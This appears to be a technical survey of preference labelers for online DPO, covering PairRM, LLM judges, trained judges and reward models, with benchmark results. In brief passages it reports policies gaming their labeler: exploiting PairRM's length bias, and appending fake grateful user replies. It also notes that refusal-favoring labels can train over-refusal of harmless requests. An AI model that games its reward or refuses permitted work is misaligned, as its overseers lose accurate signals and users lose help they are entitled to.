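All four policies improved on the benchmark, so a labeler with 0.4 billion parameters can provide useful labels for training a policy with 7 billion. SPPO did best, but its 2-point lead over Snorkel's model after length correction is smaller than the 4-point difference between the two versions of iterative DPO, so with the same labeler, training details mattered at least as much as the choice of loss.

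Both versions of DPO also became worse at mathematics. PairRM's preferences evidently did little to prevent this, though SPPO used the same labeler without losing mathematical ability.

PairRM ranked the third-round IPO policy above the SPPO one, while GPT-4 ranked them the other way around. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* attributes this to PairRM's bias towards long responses, which IPO had learned to exploit. PairRM's input limit may add to the problem, since at about four characters per token it reads only roughly the first 1,650 characters of a response. If the responses in training were as long as those on the benchmark, it would have missed about 40% of an average answer from Snorkel's final model.

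The paper argues that SPPO did not overoptimize against PairRM, because PairRM could still distinguish better responses from worse ones after three rounds. Picking the best of 16 responses with PairRM raised the final policy's length-corrected win rate by 3.6 points, compared with 5.3 points for the original model.

The paper's claim that SPPO succeeds without strong outside supervision such as GPT-4 is only partly true, because GPT-4 rated some of PairRM's training data. That data included responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the prompts for these experiments. A GPT-4 model then graded the results, so some of the measured gain may reflect preferences that the labeler and the evaluator share.

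### PairRM in 2025 and 2026

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still used PairRM in *S-SPPO*, with the same prompts and five responses per prompt as SPPO, so that the results would be comparable. They found that PairRM often gave extreme win probabilities to responses that a separate model rated as nearly identical in meaning. SPPO trains on those probabilities directly, so the policy learns sharp distinctions where there may be no real difference. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, SPPO's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 31.0 after the first round to 29.8 after the third.

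Their correction moves each win rate towards one half according to the similarity $S$ of the two responses:

$$\hat P_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The correction reduces a win rate of 0.9 to 0.52 when the two responses have a similarity of 0.95. On its own, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval after three rounds from 44.8% to 46.2%. A second change, which pushes the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart, brought it to 47.5%. These figures use GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator. An older GPT-4 evaluator gave the same SPPO policy 38.8%, so changing the evaluator moved the score more than the new method did.

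Chen and colleagues' correction treats a strong preference between similar responses as probable noise, but Jiang and colleagues originally used pairwise ranking in PairRanker to detect small differences that matter. A similarity model may score two solutions that differ in a single digit as nearly identical even though only one is correct, so the correction seems safer for open-ended chat than for mathematics or code.

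PairRM also remains available in labeling software, as the default ranker in Argilla's *pair rm*, a step in the distilabel data-generation library. But *llm-blender 0.0.2* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2024), the package's latest release, is dated April 2024, and I found little sign of new rankers of this size.

Recent online DPO experiments mostly use larger labelers than PairRM. Lanchantin and colleagues used a scalar reward model, and Oh and colleagues included one with 8 billion parameters, with a DeBERTa model as the weak labeler in their comparison. Pairwise comparison is still used in larger models. Featherless' *PairJudge RM* (2025) describes a ranker for mathematical solutions with 7.6 billion parameters, about 19 times as many as PairRM. The ranker writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers, and picks the best of many by knockout tournament.

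## Prompted language models and trained judges

An LLM judge's labels depend on the wording of the instruction and the method of turning the model's output into a verdict.

### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues called their loop, in which a language model labels two new responses at every step, online AI feedback. Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, an extra-small version of a Google language model, and their judge was PaLM 2-L, the large version. When the task was summarizing Reddit posts, each pair of summaries got its label as follows:

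1. A fixed prompt gave the judge the post and both summaries. It defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked for "1" or "2" to indicate the better summary.
2. The prompt stopped just before the answer. The code read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the judge's next token and rescaled them to add up to one.
3. The code swapped the summaries, asked again and averaged the two results, to counter position bias. The summary with the higher average became the preferred response.

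Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. If the judge gives the same summary a rescaled probability of 0.65 when the order is swapped, the average is 0.70.

Treating each labeled pair as fixed data simplifies the true gradient. The policy's weights affect the loss in two ways: they set the probabilities inside the DPO formula, and they determine which responses the policy samples in the first place. With $\ell$ as the DPO loss on a labeled pair $y_1, y_2$, the exact gradient of the expected loss has two parts:

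$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell\,\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\;\nabla_\theta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Guo and colleagues used only the first part of the gradient, by blocking gradients through sampling and labeling. This seems to lose little, because the second part lowers the probability of pairs with a high loss and so would teach the policy to write pairs whose verdict it already predicts, whether or not either response is good.

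Since the judge only orders the responses, the method also works with other losses. Guo and colleagues tried IPO and SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the policy favors the preferred response by a large enough margin. In human comparisons of summaries, online IPO beat offline IPO 65% of the time and lost 4% of the time, while online SLiC beat offline SLiC 71% of the time and lost 2%. As with DPO, the online and offline versions differed in both the responses and the labels. Online training was also more stable. With Google's Gemini Pro as the evaluator, offline DPO's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

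### Changing the labels by changing the prompt

Guo and colleagues tested how far a change to the judge's instruction can steer a policy. They used response length on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, where they trained three policies that differed only in that instruction:

| Judge's instruction | Average length (tokens) | Human quality score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more helpful response | about 120 | 4.08 |
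| The same, but prefer the shorter one when quality is similar | about 90 | 3.72 |
| Prefer the more helpful and shorter response | about 40 | 3.26 |

The policy never saw any of these instructions. It learned to be brief entirely from which responses the judge preferred.

The fine-tuned starting model scored 3.19. Guo and colleagues point out that all three policies beat it, but the one with very short answers beat it by only 0.07 points, or 8% of the gain from the plain instruction. The tie-breaking version kept 60% of that gain. Some of the drop may come from the raters, who scored general quality and may have favored longer answers. A 40-token answer also has less room to be helpful, and these scores cannot separate the two effects.

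Editing the judge's prompt can also close a loophole. In early runs, the policy learned to follow its answer with a grateful reply written on the user's behalf. Guo and colleagues added a sentence telling the judge to treat such responses as unhelpful, and the behavior stopped. This was much easier than retraining a reward model, but somebody first had to read the policy's responses and notice the problem.

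### Ways to read a verdict

Online AI feedback reads the probabilities of two tokens. Developers can get a verdict from a language model in several other ways, and can combine some of them:

- **A generated answer.** The judge writes its verdict and the code searches the text for it. This works with any model, but the judge may refuse. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, could not report results for Llama 3 on harmlessness pairs because its safety training led to so many invalid answers.
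- **Token probabilities.** The code reads how likely the judge is to name each response. The developer needs access to those probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.
- **A score for each response alone.** The judge rates one response at a time, for example from 1 to 10, and the higher score wins.
- **A rubric.** The prompt lists criteria, and the judge may give a verdict on each before the overall one. The four definitions in the summarization prompt are a simple rubric.
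- **Reasoning before the verdict.** The judge writes an explanation first, and the code reads the verdict that follows it.

The way a score is read from the judge can change the label even when the judge and prompt are fixed. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% probability of a 7 and 40% of an 8, and response B a 60% probability of a 7 and 40% of a 6. If the judge writes out its most likely score, both get a 7 and the pair is a tie. If the code averages the scores weighted by probability, A gets 7.4 and B gets 6.6.

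Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the judge's most likely score with its probability-weighted average score on pairs where the better response was known. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, mainly because it avoids ties. On a scale of 1 to 9, the most likely scores were tied for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with Llama 3.1 8B. On those pairs, the weighted average picked the right response about 70% of the time. On a scale of 1 to 99, ties rose to 20% for GPT-4o and fell only to 24% for Llama. In online DPO, tied pairs must be either discarded or labeled arbitrarily, so using the weighted average is an easy improvement wherever the probabilities are available.

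### Reasoning against direct verdicts

Wang and colleagues found that a judge often does no better when it explains itself before giving a verdict. The table gives accuracy with probability-weighted verdicts on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The Llama model is the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

| What the judge does | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, direct | Llama, reasoning first | Llama, direct |
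|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each response alone | 87.4% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Scores both in one prompt | 87.1% | 87.6% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Names the better response | 88.6% | 90.5% | 74.2% | 68.6% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in five of the six cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sharpening, in which the judge commits to a conclusion once it has written one line of argument, and its probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty. When GPT-4o scored responses separately, the spread of its score distribution fell by more than half if it reasoned first.

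The exception is a small model that has to name the better response. Without reasoning, Llama's accuracy fell by almost six points, and that of Prometheus 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model built for grading, fell from 75% to 33% on MT-Bench, which is worse than guessing. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in *Generative Reward Models*. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right response in 52% of pairs from UltraFeedback when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. A small model apparently can't make the whole comparison in a single token. Scoring both responses gives it an intermediate step, which may be why Llama did better without reasoning when it wrote two scores than when it named a winner.

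Wang and colleagues tested only one reasoning prompt per setting, asked for a brief explanation, sampled one explanation per verdict, and used models not trained to reason at length. Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 explanations from their trained judges, which restores some of the spread that a single explanation removes. The vote added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench. The evidence therefore supports direct verdicts over one short explanation, at least for scoring, but doesn't settle how either compares with a modern reasoning model.

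### Comparisons or scores

The same table shows that the better format depends on the judge. GPT-4o was most accurate when it compared the responses, 2.5 points better than when it scored them separately, while Llama was most accurate with separate scores. Wang and colleagues think that a comparison gives the judge more context, but that it takes a stronger model to use that context.

A language-model judge can rank several responses at once instead of comparing them in pairs. When GPT-4o ranked all six responses to an MT-Bench prompt directly, it ordered 87% of pairs correctly, about as many as when it compared pairs separately. Its accuracy fell to 84% when it wrote out every pairwise comparison before the ranking. A single ranking call also gives online DPO the best and worst responses.

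He and colleagues reached a different conclusion after testing ten judges, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on human preferences about summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. Every judge agreed with people more often when it scored responses from 1 to 10 than when it compared them, on every dataset with valid answers. On summaries, Qwen2 72B agreed with people 75% of the time when scoring and 71% when comparing.

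But the test probably favored scores over comparisons. He and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the two accuracies, whereas Guo and colleagues combined the two verdicts into one label. Averaging doesn't help a judge that always picks the second response. He and colleagues also don't state how they counted ties, which are common when judges write whole-number scores. Some of the gaps are also hard to explain by format alone. GPT-4 agreed with people on 79% of harmlessness pairs when it scored the responses and 56% when it compared them, using a prompt that asked for the *more harmful* response. The lower figure looks more like the result of a failed prompt than a general weakness of comparisons.

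### Direct RLAIF and Direct Advantage Regression

A judge's scores can also train a policy without preference pairs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model usually labels pairs, developers train a reward model on those labels, and the policy trains against the reward model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) removed the separate reward model in a method they called direct RLAIF, in which the judge scores each new response and the score is the reward.

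He and colleagues used a simplified version of this in Direct Advantage Regression (DAR). At each step the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the judge scores them. DAR subtracts the average of the four scores from each and divides by the standard deviation across the batch, which gives a normalized advantage $\hat A$. The policy then trains on every response as if it were a good example, with this weight:

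$$w(y) = \min\left\{\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat A(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right),\ 20\right\}$$

The first factor reduces the weight of responses that have become much more likely under the current policy $\pi_t$ than under the reference model. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how closely the new policy stays to the reference model and to the current policy.

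The argument for DAR is that scores carry more information than a binary preference, but the published settings use little of that information. He et al. set $\alpha+\beta$ to 0.05, so early in training, when the first factor is close to 1, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the weight cap of 20. If four responses score 9, 8, 6 and 5, and the standard deviation is 1, the first two both get a weight of 20 and the last two get almost nothing, so DAR in effect sorts the responses into above and below average.

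He and colleagues report that methods using AI scores needed 3 to 5 times fewer annotations than methods using AI preferences. The claim covers four score-based methods, including DAR, and the comparison changed several things besides the form of the feedback:

- **The loss.** The score-based methods used reinforcement learning or weighted fine-tuning, while the preference-based ones used DPO, IPO and SLiC.
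- **The learning rate.** It was twice as high for DAR as for the preference-based methods, and higher still for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A policy that takes larger steps can reach the same win rate with fewer labels.
- **The number of responses.** The score-based methods mostly sampled four per prompt, while a preference covers two.
- **The accuracy of the labels.** In the separate agreement test, the comparisons matched human preferences less often than the scores did.

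No experiment ran online DPO on pairs ordered by the same scores, which would have isolated the value of the scores beyond the ordering. Scores also did not always lead to a better policy. On helpfulness, GPT-4 Turbo judged online DPO better than the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 88% for RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning method, and 93% for DAR. DAR's large lead was on summaries, with 98% against 78% for online DPO, but its summaries were also about a fifth longer.

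So the combined changes may save labels, but the experiment doesn't show that switching the judge from comparisons to scores would save any for a developer who keeps DPO.

### When the policy is its own judge

In the self-rewarding method that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, the policy labels its own responses, so it needs no separate judge, and improvements in the policy may also improve the labels. Guo and colleagues consider the idea promising because picking the better of two answers is a different and easier task than writing one.

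In self-rewarding, the judge must have the same size and architecture as the policy, which matters when the policy is small. Llama 3.1 8B's direct verdicts on UltraFeedback were barely better than chance, so a policy of that kind would be training on almost random labels. Even when the model reasoned first, its accuracy was well below the 73% to 74% of reward models that Mahan and colleagues trained on the same data.

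A second difficulty is that the policy's mistakes as a writer and as a judge are likely to overlap. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will tend to write that date and also to accept it when judging, so training on its own judgments can't correct the error and may reinforce it. A separate judge may not share the error, though it is more likely to if it comes from the same model family.

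DPO on the policy's own responses trains the policy to write but does not directly train it to judge. Mahan and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues that addresses this by adding a meta-judge to assess the judgments. DPO then trains the judge on the meta-judge's preferences, so the labels still ultimately come from a language model.

A less extreme option is a separate, frozen judge the same size as the policy. Guo and colleagues tried this with PaLM 2-XS in both roles and still improved on the fine-tuned model, though by less than with a larger judge.

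### Trained judges

A trained judge learns from labeled preferences, as a reward model does, but returns its verdict as text. Developers start from a general language model, which already has some ability to judge. Training usually fixes the prompt format, which makes the judge less flexible than an untrained one.

Mahan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a judge in three main ways, which they call generative reward models:

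- **Direct verdicts.** Fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct verdict token, with no reasoning. The judge works like a classifier, except that it has no new output layer.
- **Reasoning, correct examples only.** The model writes reasoning and a verdict for each labeled pair. Training keeps the examples that reach the right verdict, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats the cycle. This recipe comes from a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR.
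- **Reasoning, correct against incorrect.** Training pairs reasoning that led to the right verdict with reasoning that led to the wrong one, and runs DPO on the judge. The loss that normally trains the policy here trains its labeler.

The direct judge, the DPO-trained judge and a scalar reward model were each about 74% accurate on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training data. The judge trained only on its own correct examples got 67%, no better than the untrained model, probably because a guess is right half the time, so many of the examples it kept had the right verdict after poor reasoning. DPO also learns from failed attempts.

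The trained judges differed more on RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources. The DPO-trained judge got 82%, compared with 79% for the direct one. When the training data was mathematics, code and logic instead, the scalar reward model was slightly better than the DPO-trained judge on similar pairs, by 94% to 90%. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, however, the DPO-trained judge scored 87%, while the scalar model did worse than chance. This result is relevant to online DPO because each update moves the policy towards responses outside the labeler's training data, although Mahan and colleagues did not test their judges in a training loop.

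The source of the reasoning also mattered. Judges first trained on GPT-4's explanations scored 63% on UltraFeedback, and reached 72% only after two more rounds of training on their own explanations. Mahan and colleagues suspect that another model's reasoning differs too much from what the judge would write to carry over to new tasks.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, deal with this by using a stronger model's reasoning only as a starting point. Their judge, built on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, goes through four stages in one continuous output:

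1. It lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial.
2. It turns the material differences into a rubric for this pair.
3. It assesses both responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and names the winner.

Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for two. One response is a plain lentil recipe, and the other is longer and well formatted but uses chicken stock. The judge should mark the stock as material and the formatting as immaterial, write a criterion that every ingredient must be vegetarian, and choose the lentil recipe.

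A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the fine-tuning examples by carrying out each stage separately on human- and model-labeled pairs. It wrote the rubric from the prompt and the list of differences, without seeing the responses, so that it could not invent criteria to justify an answer it already favored. The researchers discarded examples with the wrong verdict or with quotations that did not appear in the responses, then fine-tuned the judge on 50,000 of the remaining examples.

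Reinforcement learning then used 5,000 further pairs that the judge got right in only two to six of eight attempts. The reward for an attempt is

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{evidence}}$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{evidence}}$ measures how well the judge's stated differences and criteria match the larger model's reference list. For example, if that list has four items and the judge matches three of them with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its reward is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Another model does the matching, counting each claim once and ignoring claims beyond the length of the reference list, which removes the incentive to list as many differences as possible. Without that limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

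Adding the evidence term to a reward that had depended on the verdict alone raised accuracy only slightly on RewardBench, from 85.4% to 86.1%. It raised accuracy more on RM-Bench, a benchmark built to catch judges that respond to style, from 71.8% to 76.1%. The share of verdicts that were right without the matching evidence fell from 21.6% to 5.1%, which shows that the judge learned to give the same reasons as the larger Qwen model, though these aren't necessarily the reasons people had.

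The 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 81.1% over both benchmarks, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o, the best of the prompted judges. But the prompted judges were all models from 2024, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench. ArmoRM, an older scalar reward model, got 90.4% on RewardBench.

Judges can also be trained to make their scores consistent with their comparisons. A judge may give response A an 8 and response B a 7, then prefer B when it sees both, so a developer using its scores and another using its comparisons could train a policy in opposite directions. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes a judge on examples that include an explicit rubric. It then runs DPO on pairs of judgments to reduce the influence of features such as length and order, and finishes with reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between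 scores and comparisons.

On a test set with human labels, the 8-billion-parameter version reached 76.8% agreement, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from. Leaving out the consistency stage lowered agreement to 74.5%, and leaving out either of the other stages lowered it by between one and three points, so no single stage accounts for the improvement. Qwen2.5, a general model with 72 billion parameters, reached 72.8% on the same test without any training as a judge.

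## Agreement with human preferences

FairJudge agrees with human labels 76.8% of the time. Whether that is close to the best any labeler can do depends on how often people agree with one another about the same pairs.

### The ceiling

Suppose 75% of people prefer response A to response B. A labeler that picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 75% of the time, and no labeler can do better on that pair, because the other 25% of people prefer B. Two randomly chosen people agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), since both must prefer A or both must prefer B.

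Across many pairs, let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the more popular response in a pair. Then $a$, the rate at which two people agree, and $c$, the highest agreement a labeler can reach with one person, are averages over pairs:

$$a = \mathbb{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big], \qquad c = \mathbb{E}[p], \qquad a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)}$$

The ceiling equals $a$ if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. It reaches the upper limit if the majority is the same size on every pair. For example, if two people agree on 70% of pairs, the ceiling is between 70% and 82%. A labeler can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other, and a labeler that only matches the rate of agreement between people may still have room to improve.

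Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked seven people to compare the same 23 pairs of responses, mostly to everyday requests. Two raters preferred the same response 62% of the time, which means the best possible judge would match a single rater on between 62% and 75% of these pairs. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary chat, since the researchers chose 21 of the pairs because LLM judges disagreed on them. In the gold-label test that Liu and colleagues ran for Skywork-Reward-V2, people without LLM tools matched the gold label on 76% of subjective pairs. That figure is probably too high for ordinary chat, because the annotators had prioritized clear-cut pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide.

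People seem to disagree mainly about what matters in a response. The seven raters also judged which response had more of two or three particular qualities, and they agreed on these judgments 92% of the time. For a question about choosing a stand mixer, they agreed completely on all three qualities but split evenly on which response was better, so any labeler would agree with them 50% of the time on such a pair.

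A mathematics problem has a correct answer, so $p$ should be close to 1 among people who check the work, and the ceiling is close to 100%. A labeler with 75% agreement is then only halfway between guessing and perfect agreement, and one in four of its DPO pairs pushes the policy towards the worse solution. People who don't check the work are a poor standard here, because LLM judges with human-labeled examples did better than unaided people on objective pairs in the gold-label test.

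### What the current tests measure

Four benchmarks supply most of the recent scores:

- Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. The preference part contains 16,000 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena. The correctness part uses questions with known answers from five older tests, covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following, with 32 model responses to each question.
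- JudgeBench contains pairs from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, in which one response is correct.
- RM-Bench contains pairs that may differ by only a few words, such as a change that introduces a factual error. It has versions in which the two responses match in style and versions in which the wrong response has the more attractive style.
- RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts with responses from 20 models and some from people. For most prompts, the labeler has to find the one good response among four.

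*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. To test instruction following, it adds constraints that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". It also includes questions with many equally good answers, such as a request for a color of the rainbow. A labeler should score every correct color above every wrong one, without a large gap between correct answers such as red and green.

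Choosing the best of four responses is much harder than choosing the better of two. Random guessing is right only 25% of the time. A labeler that picks the better response in 90% of pairs would find the best of four only about 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. This partly explains why reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. It also means that 80% accuracy on RewardBench 2 is a better result than 80% on JudgeBench.

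Of these tests, only the preference part of PPE measures agreement with what users preferred. The others mostly measure whether a labeler picks the response that meets a stated standard. Malik and colleagues chose that approach because they considered pairwise preferences too subjective as a target.

### A trained reward model against a panel of judges

Liu and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2 on seven test sets: the two parts of PPE, the other three benchmarks above, the original RewardBench, and RMB, whose labels came from GPT-4 ratings that people then checked. They compared it with a panel of all the LLM judges that had helped label its training data, with each judge answering several times where the budget allowed.

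The table also includes GPT-4o alone and J1, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before giving its verdict. Both Skywork models have 8 billion parameters, and the experimental one also used reversed labels. A dash means no score was available.

| Benchmark | Skywork, main release | Skywork, experimental | Panel of LLM judges | GPT-4o | J1 (trained judge) |
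|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 | 67.7 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 | 73.1 | 82.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 64.9 | – |
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| RMB | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 | 73.8 | – |
| **Average** | **85.8** | **88.6** | **86.0** | **70.4** | – |

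The headline comparison, 88.6 for the reward model against 86.0 for the panel, uses the experimental version of the reward model. The main release scores about the same as the panel. The panel scores 2 to 8 points higher than both versions on JudgeBench and the correctness part of PPE, and lower than both on everything else.

Skywork AI ran the comparison on its own product and chose the judges, the prompt and the number of answers per judge. It couldn't afford many answers from the most expensive models, so a panel with a larger budget might have scored higher. Malik and colleagues also report 84.1 for the main release on RewardBench 2, which gives some outside support for that one number.

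The result for human votes should be tested independently. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model in the same way on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes alone, and it scored only 69.4% on PPE's votes, which come from the same website. Skywork scored 77% to 80%, a large improvement given that Arena votes are a small part of its training data. Liu and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmarks, and a stricter second check found no further contamination, so leakage isn't the obvious explanation for the improvement.

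Reasoning for longer makes a single judge much more accurate on problems with a correct answer. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75% on JudgeBench at its low reasoning setting and 86% at its high one, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. The loss of accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw with brief explanations therefore may not apply to models trained to reason at length. But such training doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since J1 has had it and only matches GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

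### Judges from 2026

Cao and colleagues tested 21 open-weight judges, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on 11,765 pairs from 17 datasets. Kimi K3, the largest, was the most accurate at 72.7%. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B each reached 71.6% with about a hundredth as many parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion, got 69.8%.

The averages hide a sharp division between datasets with human preferences and datasets with checkable answers. The table gives accuracy for three of the judges, with no adaptation to any dataset:

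| Test pairs | Qwen3.6 27B | Muse Glimmer 30B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human preferences* | | | |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.5 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| PPE, human votes | 66.4 | 64.9 | 66.7 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues | 61.6 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Summaries | 69.2 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| *Benchmark labels* | | | |
| JudgeBench | 90.9 | 81.2 | 71.4 |
| PPE, correctness | 78.6 | 76.4 | 63.0 |
| RM-Bench | 80.1 | 83.6 | 62.6 |
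| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 93.5 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| IF-RewardBench (instruction following) | 65.3 | 64.4 | 53.0 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the leaderboards. Cao and colleagues left out ties and screened the pairs using judgments from Qwen3.5 27B, which could favor the closely related Qwen3.6. They collected each overall verdict with the responses shown in only one order, and counted unreadable answers as wrong.

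Even so, the pattern is hard to explain by the screening alone. The three judges are within 4 points of each other on all four sets of human preferences in the table, but up to 21 points apart on the benchmark labels. They are, however, 13.5 points apart on MT-Bench's human judgments, which the table leaves out. Over two years, newer models have become much better at checking answers but only slightly better at predicting votes. Qwen3.6 27B scores about 30 points higher than GPT-4o did on JudgeBench, while on PPE's human votes the best 2026 judge in the test, Kimi K3, reached 69.7%, only 2 points above GPT-4o.

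Noise in the votes is one explanation, and a second experiment in *JudgeProfile* partly supports it. Cao and colleagues had each judge compare responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and humor, and then learned how much weight to give each quality from each dataset's labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmarks. This raised average accuracy across all the datasets from 66.5% to 72.0%, but the best of the 21 adapted judges still reached only 67% on Chatbot Arena votes. If the judges differed from the voters only in their priorities, learning the voters' priorities should have helped more. However, the method assumed one fixed set of weights for each dataset, which can't represent a user who wants detail in one answer and brevity in the next.

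The ceiling on agreement with human preferences must be above 67% if Skywork's result on PPE is correct. A reward model trained on a lot of preference data may learn regularities in voting that a general judge hasn't learned and that a weighted list of qualities can't represent.

### Agreement by kind of prompt

RewardBench 2 gives a finer breakdown by task, though only for models up to 2025. LMUnit 72B is a generative reward model that checks a response against tests written for that request. The other two judges are general models.

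| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | LMUnit 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Several equally good answers | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |

**Mathematics and code.** Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the reward model by 12 points on mathematics, which fits the panel's lead on correctness tests. A reasoning model can work through the problem before judging a solution, while a scalar reward model has to assess it in a single pass. The reasoning model also did better on JudgeBench's coding pairs, where o3-mini at its high setting got every pair right and Skywork's main release got 79%. On the benchmark's mathematics pairs, however, the two were about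 level, with o3-mini at 88% and the reward model at 89%.

**Knowledge.** On JudgeBench's knowledge questions the order reverses, and the reward model scores 77% to o3-mini's 68%. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Liu and colleagues think the size and variety of their training data helped the reward model with facts. Judges with web search might do better than either.

**Precise instructions.** All four do badly here, though 66% is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Language models struggle to count words or check that a letter never appears, but a developer can easily check such constraints in code before the labeler sees the pair.

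**Safety.** Reward models score very well on the safety test, but its design may make it easier than it sounds. Each item has one response that declines a request and three that comply, and the correct choice is to decline. A labeler that always preferred refusals would therefore score highly, but a policy trained on its labels would also learn to refuse harmless requests. In preference data where people weighed helpfulness against harm, such as Anthropic's dialogues, the 2026 judges agreed with them only 62% to 64% of the time.

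**Long responses.** Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, collected votes on 6,858 pairs of web applications. Two anonymous models built a site or game from the same request, and the user tried both and chose one. The judge could read up to 32,000 tokens of code per application. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the users 65.6% of the time from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a recording of an AI agent clicking through the application added as well. The extra information did not significantly improve agreement for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna.

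A reward model that Chi and colleagues trained from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 20,160 earlier votes agreed with human preferences 68.2% of the time from code and 70.2% with the recording. It did slightly better than the LLM judges even though the test applications were newer and more advanced than those in its training data. Part of the difficulty with long outputs is thus that the labeler and the person judge different things. A user who plays a game notices at once that the character falls through the floor, while a judge that sees only the code has to work this out from thousands of lines.

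### Pairs inside the loop

In online DPO, both responses usually come from the same policy, so they tend to share a style, a level of knowledge and often the same mistakes. They are therefore likely to differ less in quality than responses from two unrelated models. The same labeler agrees with humans less often as this difference in quality shrinks.

To see how much, suppose a labeler's score is the true quality of a response plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and that people follow the Bradley-Terry model:

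| Difference in true quality | Labeler picks the better response | A person picks the better response | Labeler and person agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 88% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 62% | 53% |

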